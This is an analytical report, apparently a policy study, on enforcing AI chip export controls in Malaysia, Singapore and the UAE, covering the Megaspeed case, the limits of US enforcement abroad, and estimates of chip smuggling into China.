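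In 2002, Malaysian officers could not have held SCOPE's crates for lack of a permit. Officers might have been able to make the airport seizures without the new permit requirement, because a false description can be an offence under ordinary customs rules. But the requirement gave them a reason to look for AI servers among the electric components. Both seizures came before the Nvidia scandal and the American rule of November 2026, so Malaysian officials were not simply reacting to those.

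The customs department said the syndicate sent the servers through Malaysia so that they would face no restrictions on the way to their next destination. Smugglers apparently still thought a stop in Malaysia made their cargo look harmless.

### Permits on the way out, no records on the way in

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies bring in 1,000 servers. Data centres in Johor run 900 of them, 40 leave with permits, and smugglers send 60 to China declared as electric components. Officials who control only exports see the 40 permit applications and whatever they find in the crates they open. With a register of imports, they could see that 60 servers were missing and which importers to visit.

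Johari has therefore asked Washington to name the companies and data-centre operators that import advanced chips, so that Malaysia can keep its own registry and check whether the equipment leaves the country. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules without such records. Washington will soon have much of this information from licence applications and sellers' reports, but Nvidia and the server makers hold most of the names of earlier buyers.

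Malaysia could also collect the names itself by making importers register. In a step towards this, Johari said on 12 November 2026 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. Companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, location and the number of graphics processors (the type of chip Nvidia sells as AI accelerators) they were bringing in.

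It is unclear whether this is the law that the economy ministry had announced three weeks earlier. That law, the Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, is meant to cover energy, water and data centres' benefits to the local economy, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). It should reach the cabinet in 2027. A rule that covered only planned data centres would also miss those already running, as well as trading companies with no plans to build one.

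Malaysia's permits also apply only to chips that leave the country, so an operator that rents out its servers to Chinese customers breaks none of the Malaysian rules described here. When reporters asked Johari about Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, he said that if the company bought its processors for use in its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it.

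Malaysia's government did more in the three weeks after BIS issued its November rule than in most of the previous year. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements once Washington had communicated them officially, according to *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026). A day later, a deputy minister announced a review of past chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

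### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia may already have promised Washington much more than permits. The two governments signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in October 2025, and its preamble, in the copy published by the American Presidency Project, refers to "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters". The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions only cooperation on export controls.

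Critics in Malaysia read the text as going further. The blog charleshector (2025) quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US", and says the article also requires Malaysia to help stop its nationals from dealing with companies on the Entity List. A government bound by that wording would have difficulty claiming to be neutral on unilateral sanctions.

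The agreement had not taken effect by the middle of 2026. Johari said in July that MPs would be consulted before any decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). There was little commercial urgency to ratify it, since trade with the United States had grown by 10.1 per cent in the first four months of the year without it (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026).

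The tariff is still in dispute. In late November Johari said talks would run into the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Malaysia wants to pay no more than the 19 per cent set in the agreement, and American officials have mentioned a range of 18 to 25 per cent.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, does not seem to think Malaysia must follow every American control. On 1 December he accepted the new American chip rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The agreement cannot have led to the permits of July 2025, because the two governments signed it three months later, but the tariff talks that produced it were already under way by July.

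### Comparing the hubs

The best-known comparison of national controls is the Peddling Peril Index. ISIS, the research group that traced Khan's aluminium, first published it in January 2018. It ranks 200 countries and territories on a scale of 1,300 points. A country can earn up to 100 points for its international commitments, 200 for its legislation, 200 for its ability to monitor and detect trade in strategic goods, 400 for its ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes, and 400 for its enforcement.

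A government that had signed every treaty and passed a perfect law, but did nothing else, would score 300 points, or 23 per cent. That low score is sensible for laws that exist mainly on paper. But the index began after both hubs had legislated, so it cannot show whether the laws improved their export controls. Because the index also gives weight to finance, a hub could rise in the ranking by supervising its banks better, even if its customs officers inspected no more cargo.

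What each hub's own authorities have done is a cruder measure, but closer to the question.

| Hub | Export control law | What its own authorities have done |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2007 | Stopped five cargoes between March 2008 and July 2009 |
| Malaysia | 2010 | Seized 102 AI servers in two operations in 2026; police investigation open since April 2025 |
| Singapore | 2003 | Charged five people and six companies with fraud, money laundering and related offences over AI servers |

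Malaysia requires permits for AI chips, so its customs officers can seize chips that lack one. Singapore's fraud charges have so far brought more people to court than Malaysia's permit rule. There is no public record of anything comparable for AI chips in the UAE.

Seizure counts do not show which hub lets the most through, because a hub with many seizures may have good officers or a lot of smuggling. Only an estimate of the whole trade could distinguish the two.

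### What made them act

The Khan scandal, American pressure, the UN mandate and the hubs' interest in trade could each explain the laws, but the timing best fits American pressure.

| Date | What happened | What the hub did |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2004 | Khan's network exposed; Resolution 1540 adopted | The UAE joined American port-security programmes; Malaysia passed no export control law |
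| February 2007 | BIS proposed Country Group C | The UAE closed Mayrow in March and passed its law in August |
| April 2010 | Nuclear security summit in Washington | Malaysia's lower house passed the Strategic Trade Bill |
| July 2025 | President Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff | Malaysia required permits for American AI chips |
| November 2026 | Nvidia scandal; BIS required licences for Malaysia | Malaysia reviewed past shipments, considered a data-centre law and asked for buyers' names |

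The scandal on its own explains little about the timing, since the UAE waited three and a half years to legislate and Malaysia six. Goods had also been diverted through Dubai well before 2004. In 1982 a West German trader, Alfred Hempel, sent 70 tonnes of heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need, from China to Dubai, and 60 tonnes of it went on to India. The UAE did not legislate after that, or after Germany's 1996 warning about Dubai. The Khan affair may have been politically necessary for a law, but it was not enough to produce one.

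Resolution 1540 imposed the same duty on both countries on the same day, so it cannot explain why one legislated three years before the other. Their neighbours had the same duty, yet five of the eleven ASEAN members still had no export control legislation in March 2026. The resolution may have mattered more in helping governments justify their laws, because a minister can defend a permit system more easily as a duty to the UN than as a favour to Washington.

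American pressure worked partly because both governments had trade to lose if Washington restricted licences or raised tariffs. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and few of those projects can succeed without American chips. But trade also limits how strictly a hub will enforce export controls. Dubai's trade with Iran through its ports grew from 4.3 billion dirhams in 1997 to 12 billion in 2001, and Malaysia's data centres depend heavily on Chinese customers. Each government therefore had a reason to do only enough to satisfy Washington.

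The dates are weaker evidence than they seem that American pressure produced the laws, because Washington was pressing the hubs in most years and almost any new law would have followed some American demand. Drafting papers would be better evidence. If they showed that Emirati ministries were already working on a bill in 2005, the Group C proposal only sped up that work. A comparison with hubs that had the same UN duty but faced no American threat would also help. If those hubs legislated just as quickly, the threats mattered less than the dates suggest.

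The strongest evidence would be Malaysian customs regularly stopping sensitive goods that were not American, or that were going to buyers Washington did not care about, because that effort would be hard to attribute to American pressure. Another test will come in 2027, when the tariff talks should finish and the data-centre bill should reach the cabinet. If the government still wants operators to declare their processors once the tariff is settled, it probably wants the information for its own purposes.

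## Whether Washington can enforce abroad without the host state

BIS has few officers abroad, and they need the host government's consent to work there. This limits Washington's ability to inspect warehouses itself, which might work better than relying on trading hubs if those hubs act mostly when Washington threatens them. The best test so far is Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Washington moved to put on the Entity List in November 2026. American agencies had been investigating it since 2024, and Singapore and Malaysia had also looked into it, yet nobody has publicly accounted for about 50,000 of its Nvidia processors.

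### Eleven officers abroad

BIS's overseas staff, called export control officers, work from American embassies and consulates, where they check on buyers and deal with the host government's enforcement agencies. There were 11 in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), which covered a proposal to raise the number to at least 20. In September 2024, BIS's enforcement chief, Matthew Axelrod, had said the agency had about 11 and would like more.

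Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* describes 11 officers in nine locations, the newest in Taiwan and Finland. At least seven posts must have had only one officer. Singapore and Dubai each have a post. Singapore's covers Southeast Asia, so one officer may have had to watch Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while the region's data-centre industry boomed.

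BIS has grown mostly in the United States. GAO found that its funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years and that funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025) reports that the enforcement arm gained 76 positions in that period, for a total of 247. At least 65 of those 76 positions must have been domestic, even if every officer abroad was a new hire.

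BIS officers make two kinds of end-use check. They examine the buyer before BIS rules on an application, which is a pre-licence check, or look for the goods after delivery, which is a post-shipment verification. Until November 2026, most sales of AI chips to Malaysian and Singaporean companies needed no licence, so there was no application to prompt a pre-licence check. For those sales, officers could only look for the servers after they had arrived or were due.

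BIS made roughly 1,500 checks in the 2023 fiscal year. It works in about 60 countries, according to a summary of the House bill on congress.wiki (2025), so the average country would get about 25 checks a year. The 11 officers would each have had to finish nearly three a week to make them all, but they have help. Axelrod said that BIS sometimes sends agents from the United States on trips to make checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). Staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, also make some checks. GAO examined this practice for firearms and found that, without guidance for these staff, BIS could not be reasonably sure that they were qualified or impartial.

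The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in June that officers verify less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. That share might be enough if they picked the right shipments, since most exports are harmless. But the office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), issued a month earlier, found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on suspected violations. That audit covered the controls on Russia and Belarus, and BIS accepted four of its six recommendations.

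Hubs seem to get less attention than their importance justifies. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS lacked the money for enough checks, and had made only a limited number in countries where companies were known to be sending chips on to Russia. The Trump administration wants to add 40 officers abroad in fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. That would bring the total to about 50 if Congress funds it. More officers would help, but each would still depend on the host state.

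### What the host has to agree to

A host government has to accept an American export control officer as a member of the embassy's staff, and diplomatic law lets it limit the embassy's size. It also has to tolerate the officer's visits to companies. If a company refuses to let the officer in, only the host's own police can get a warrant and force entry. In China, American officers make these visits under a 2004 understanding, and a Chinese commerce ministry official goes with them.

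In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage host governments from refusing checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins moving the company onto its Unverified List. Companies on that list cannot receive American goods under licence exceptions, and sellers must get extra statements from them. If the government still blocks the check after another 60 days, BIS begins moving the company onto the Entity List, which cuts off its access to American technology.

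This pressure works on a company that expects to keep buying, so it should worry a large data-centre operator in Johor much more than a front company that has already received its servers and shipped them to Shenzhen.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed started in 2023 and rented data centre space for the Nvidia hardware it bought. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of this hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. That leaves a gap of about 50,000, or about 37 per cent of the imports, which would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average price Megaspeed paid.

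The gap does not prove that anyone sent chips to China. Some of the chips could have been in storage or transit, or Megaspeed could have lawfully resold them to another company in the region. The two figures may also describe different dates, in which case imports that arrived after Nvidia's count would look like missing chips. Epoch AI treats the diversion as an allegation, and its range for the number diverted starts at zero. But 50,000 processors would fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers, which is a lot to have in storage or transit, and a company that still had them could presumably show them to an inspector.

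AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Megaspeed said in mid-November 2026 that its business was legitimate and lawful and that it complied with American export controls.

Nvidia was able to do the counting with only the customer's permission, because a supplier visiting a data centre exercises no government power. An American officer doing the same would need Malaysia's agreement. For chips that still report their location, BIS could look at the records from Nvidia's tracking software without sending anyone.

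### Two investigations of one company

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the American inquiry in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. These steps required no action by Singapore or Malaysia.

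Singapore's police and customs officers had been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, since February 2025 because they might have made false declarations when they bought servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry said it first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers came to check on the company. So American investigators had been working on a Singaporean company for at least six months without telling Singapore, and for four of those months Singapore's police were investigating it too.

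The two governments describe that day differently. The American departments called it an enforcement action, in which BIS agents made the check "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's ministry called it a voluntary check by BIS, and said that Singapore's police interviewed her the same day as part of their own investigation. Both accounts can be true, but "voluntary" implies that Megaspeed could legally have turned the Americans away. Singapore's police, however, used their own powers to take Huang's passport, because she was not based in Singapore and they wanted to stop her leaving.

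They kept her passport for eight months. In February 2026 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which prosecutes crimes in Singapore, concluded that there was too little evidence that she had committed any offence over the declarations. But the police found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, an alternative to prosecution, and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. Reuters could not establish her whereabouts in November.

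Those eight months were probably Washington's best chance to get custody of her. The Justice Department had taken over the criminal investigation after the June visit, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). If American prosecutors had charged her, they could have asked Singapore to arrest and extradite her. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a charge of breaking American chip controls might not have been enough, though a fraud charge might have been. No charges against Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November 2026. The prosecutors may also have lacked the evidence to charge her.

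### Who withheld what from whom

On 12 November 2026, after the scandal broke, Singapore's ministry complained publicly that police had still received only limited help in investigating Megaspeed's servers. It said that the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, and that police wanted to know whether somebody had then sent them elsewhere. This required comparing the companies' declarations with records in the countries the servers came from and went to. Police asked the American server maker Supermicro for information but got little. At a meeting on 7 July 2025 they asked American officials to help secure its cooperation, and from September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

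More help from Washington over Supermicro might have changed nothing in Singapore's case against Alice Huang. Epoch AI believes that Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia itself and a server maker called Aivres. If so, Supermicro's files would have mattered mainly to the other companies in the same Singaporean investigation, such as Aperia, whose executives are accused of lying to Supermicro. Washington may also have had a reason to keep quiet, since prosecutors in New York were preparing charges against Supermicro's co-founder and might have feared a leak. But they unsealed that indictment in March 2026, and Singapore was still complaining about the lack of help in November.

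The American statement four days later did not answer the complaint. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its press release on the Supermicro arrests. Wong Pei Ting reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was asked on 24 November whether Washington had helped enough and replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

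The rest of the evidence was in Malaysia, where the servers went. Its trade minister said on 10 November that Megaspeed's local company, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation. On 13 November his ministry said that it had never cleared either company. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that, according to the ministry, its officers visited data centres used by Speedmatrix as part of routine monitoring of the industry. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country and, if so, whether they had left lawfully.

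The statements contradict each other less if the ministry only started checking between them, as the scandal grew. Malaysian law also provides limited grounds to act. If Megaspeed sent servers abroad before Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025, it would not have broken that rule, although a false customs declaration would still have been an offence. A routine visit could confirm that the servers in the room were real, but not how many had once been there.

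### The listing of 23 November

Washington eventually used the Entity List, which does not require the host state's consent. In a rule filed on 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the list. Of the seven, three are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. The rule did not assert that any diversion had happened. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, makes these decisions and does not need the proof a court would require.

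The listing goes further than Nvidia's refusal to sell, which bound only Nvidia. It also covers spare parts and software that fall under American export regulations, so the existing servers may become harder to maintain. But the listing does not oblige Malaysia to seize those servers, and it does nothing to recover the missing ones.

The timing is harder to defend. BIS acted 17 months after the June 2025 visit and less than two weeks after the scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive. Nothing outside Washington prevented it from listing Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) confirms that it had not done so by 10 November 2026. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since the visit. The Justice Department may have wanted Commerce to wait for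 a criminal case.

The announcement of an investigation had some of the same effects as the listing, since it had already frightened Malaysian lenders and investors in Megaspeed's landlord, YTL Power. Washington can hurt a company abroad through its lenders and landlords without sending anyone to the country. This also hurts the lenders' and landlords' other business, and the companies cannot contest the allegation in court.

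### The *BBC China* and the hubs' consent

In 2003 Washington stopped the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* after they had passed through two hubs, without asking either hub to intervene. It instead needed the consent of Germany, which had authority over the ship's owner, and Italy, which controlled the port where officials opened the containers.

Washington rarely has the opportunity to intercept AI chips in transit. A ship from Dubai to Libya through the Suez Canal passes close to several American allies, but a server flown from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong need not land anywhere on the way. At sea, an American warship generally needs permission from the state where a merchant ship is registered before boarding it. Washington has standing agreements with some of the largest registries, including Panama and Liberia, but they cover only weapons of mass destruction and related materials, and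 it would be difficult to argue that a commercial AI server falls into either category.

The friendly governments in the chip trade are mostly at the start of the route. Taiwan makes the chips and some of the servers, and it has charged nine people over shipments to China. An officer in Keelung can stop a crate if he knows that the Malaysian buyer is a front. As with the *BBC China*, that takes intelligence, which Washington would have to share before the crate left.

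### What Washington did alone

| Step in the Megaspeed case | Who took it | What it needed abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Get records of sales (May 2025) | Commerce, from Nvidia | Nothing |
| Stop Nvidia's sales (June 2025) | Nvidia | Nothing |
| Visit the company in Singapore (24 June 2025) | BIS, with Singaporean officers by the American account | Singapore's agreement and the company's |
| Stop the chief executive leaving (June 2025 to February 2026) | Singapore's police | Singapore's own law |
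| Count the processors at Megaspeed's sites | Nvidia | Megaspeed's permission |
| Find out whether servers left Malaysia | Malaysia's trade ministry and customs, from November 2026 | Malaysian customs records |
| Cut off American supplies from every seller (23 November 2026) | BIS and other American departments | Nothing |
| Seize servers in Malaysia | Nobody | A Malaysian offence and Malaysian officers |

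Washington could find out what Megaspeed had bought and stop it from buying more. These were considerable powers, and Khan's pursuers had nothing like them because most of his suppliers were not American. But Washington could not establish by itself where the processors were or who had them, and it could not detain the person who ran the company. Its powers could protect future shipments, but much of the hardware may already have gone by June 2025.

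Criminal cases follow the same pattern. The two departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under President Trump. The suspects they have arrested were within reach of American officers, but Supermicro's former Taiwan manager, Steven Chang, remains at large.

The Megaspeed case reflects Washington's priorities as well as its limits. Washington could have listed the company and raised the case with Singapore sooner, but neither step would have put American investigators in a Malaysian customs office, where the records of any re-export would be.

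### The mechanism that Singapore offered

Officials from both countries spent much of November repairing the damage. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case with the American deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, during her visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. Neither side disclosed what facts they had reviewed. Three days later she said the two governments would stay in contact about both the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November they had agreed to follow up on arrangements for Singapore's trusted access to American technology. The prime minister offered a mechanism for American enforcement six days later.

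Neither government has published a design for the mechanism. If it only gives BIS officers easier access to warehouses in Singapore, it will not achieve much, because few of the chips billed in Singapore ever enter the country. The useful evidence there is information such as invoices, bank records, end-user statements and the names of the people behind a company. American investigators would need Singapore's agencies to hand most of this over, and Singapore would want Washington's records from Supermicro and other sellers in return. The prime minister mentioned information-sharing in the same sentence as enforcement, so the two may already be part of one bargain.

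The arrangement could also help Singapore's government at home, because it can keep saying that it does not enforce American law if American officers do the checking under an agreed procedure. Beijing may not accept this distinction, since Singapore would still be helping those officers inspect Chinese customers' suppliers. Singapore has a stronger reason to accept that risk than it had a year ago, because its companies now need American licences for advanced chips.

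An agreement with Singapore alone would not cover Malaysia, where Megaspeed's servers went. Malaysia wants Washington to name the buyers, and Washington needs Malaysian export records to find out what happened to the 50,000 processors. The two governments have announced no similar mechanism, and American agencies may hesitate to share details of a criminal investigation with a Malaysian ministry that changed its account within three days.

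### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be a serial-number check. Nvidia and the server makers should know which machines they sold to Megaspeed, and Nvidia has catalogued those it found, so comparing the two lists would identify the missing ones. If American investigators then traced those machines to buyers in China using only sellers' files, bank transfers and intelligence, they would have shown that they can solve such a case without the host state, but not if they needed an export declaration from Malaysian customs to trace the machines beyond Kuala Lumpur airport. The machines may also turn up in a warehouse in Johor, which would make Megaspeed's denial much more credible.

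An American indictment in the Megaspeed case would help for the same reason. Prosecutors usually describe in some detail how a scheme worked, so the indictment would show how much of the evidence came from Singapore or Malaysia. A long period without an indictment would be harder to interpret, because prosecutors drop cases for lack of evidence or for political reasons.

The licence requirement of 19 November will provide a broader test over the next year or two. BIS can now demand a visit before it approves a sale to a Malaysian company, and a buyer who refuses gets no chips. Buyers have most reason to grant access before a sale is approved, so officers may need less pressure from the host government. It is unclear whether 11 officers can make enough of these visits. BIS could measure the result by comparing how often it finds goods missing in countries that help with checks and in countries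 that only tolerate them. It would first have to record the outcomes of its checks properly, and its inspector general found in May 2026 that it was not doing so.

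## How much gets through and how much it matters

BIS does not record its checks well enough to show how many chips go missing, so the best estimate of the total comes from outside government. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

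Each chip is counted by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100's, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half. Epoch AI thinks the 660,000 represents roughly 466,000 actual chips.

### Counting the cases

Epoch AI's first method starts outside China, with a dozen allegations from indictments and press investigations. It excludes attempts known to have failed. The listed cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case, at about 141,000, and Megaspeed's missing processors, at about 111,000, make up nine-tenths of that total.

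Some smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI divides the listed total by the share it thinks has been detected. The estimate depends heavily on that share.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total implied by 282,000 listed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 350,000 |
| 60% | About 470,000 |
| 25% | About 1.1 million |
| 10% | About 2.8 million |

Epoch AI uses a middle value of about 25 per cent for the detection rate of chip smuggling. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note gives the top as 60. The middle value draws on research into tax evasion, where about 25 per cent of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33 per cent. Epoch AI argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because catching one fraudulent trader exposes his earlier deals too. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Detection may also depend on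 size, since a company that orders $2.5 billion worth of servers is much more likely to attract an audit than a student carrying six chips. The detected share could therefore be much higher for chips than for smugglers.

The totals in the table are too high in one respect, because they treat every allegation as true. Epoch AI instead counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors, and it assumes that the reports in general are about 80 per cent accurate. Taking the middle of each range cuts the 282,000 to roughly 150,000, and dividing by 25 per cent gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

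The result depends heavily on Megaspeed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the processors, without saying how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the same rough arithmetic gives about 435,000 instead of 610,000. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

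### Counting the sellers

The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and traders advertise them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, based on newspaper investigations that found 70 to 100. Sales per vendor are much less certain, at between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With 75 vendors, total sales would be 120,000 chips a year if each sold 1,600, and 900,000 if each sold 12,000.

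Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling, so their chips never pass through dealers. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and scales up its total to include the rest. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages the two results, giving more weight to the cases. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the sellers' figure than you would expect from the weighting, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median.

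The two methods roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, because five of the dozen cases also appear in the evidence on sellers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in about three months of 2025, and some of those chips may have been in the Supermicro servers from the American indictment. This overlap makes the agreement weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. It does not count any chips twice, because Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them.

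### Earlier estimates

Estimates have risen quickly since 2023, when researchers still thought the trade was small. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. In *Written Testimony*, the policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Washington tightened its controls. He said that by mid-2024 journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

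The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first prominent estimate in June 2025. In it, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) based this partly on 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can list chips they don't have, and several sellers can list the same ones.

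Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then used the CNAS figure to project 2025. Epoch AI compared its results with both.

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | The two combined: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

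Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI thinks about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed more of the older H100s. The similar totals are only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting sellers. If vendors sell far fewer chips than CNAS assumed, all three figures are too high.

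### Evidence since April 2026

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors or indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because a trader has a reason to declare servers as electric components when they leave Malaysia but much less reason to lie when they arrive in China, where selling them is legal.

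The missing $3.2 billion is more than 200 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS found by searching for named chips. At the price Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro servers, it would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the central estimate. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because Malaysia may list a shipment that goes through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong, while China lists it as an import from Malaysia. Also, not every server contains restricted chips.

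Grunewald gathers other evidence from the autumn, including press reports that identify the buyer in the Supermicro case as OBON, a company in Bangkok. The $2.5 billion worth of servers it bought would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the prosecutors' claim that most of the servers went elsewhere.

The largest new allegation is much less certain. Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list and about half of Epoch's central estimate. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 chips were Megaspeed's, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

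If the allegation is even half true, the detected share before 2026 was low, and the upper part of Epoch AI's range becomes more likely. The smaller EarthMade case supports the same conclusion because it was not on the April list.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Remote use was mostly lawful until November 2026, so this figure measures how far the controls fell short of their purpose, while Epoch AI's figure measures how much smugglers violated them.

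### What Nvidia says

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that there was any evidence of diversion, and reportedly told Congress so in March 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not tell where they were. Nvidia responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

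Huang changed his account in December. After closed-door questioning in the House on 1 December, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted. Two days later Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still believed Megaspeed had not diverted any, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Huang also said that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). None of these reports gives a figure from Nvidia for how many chips were smuggled.

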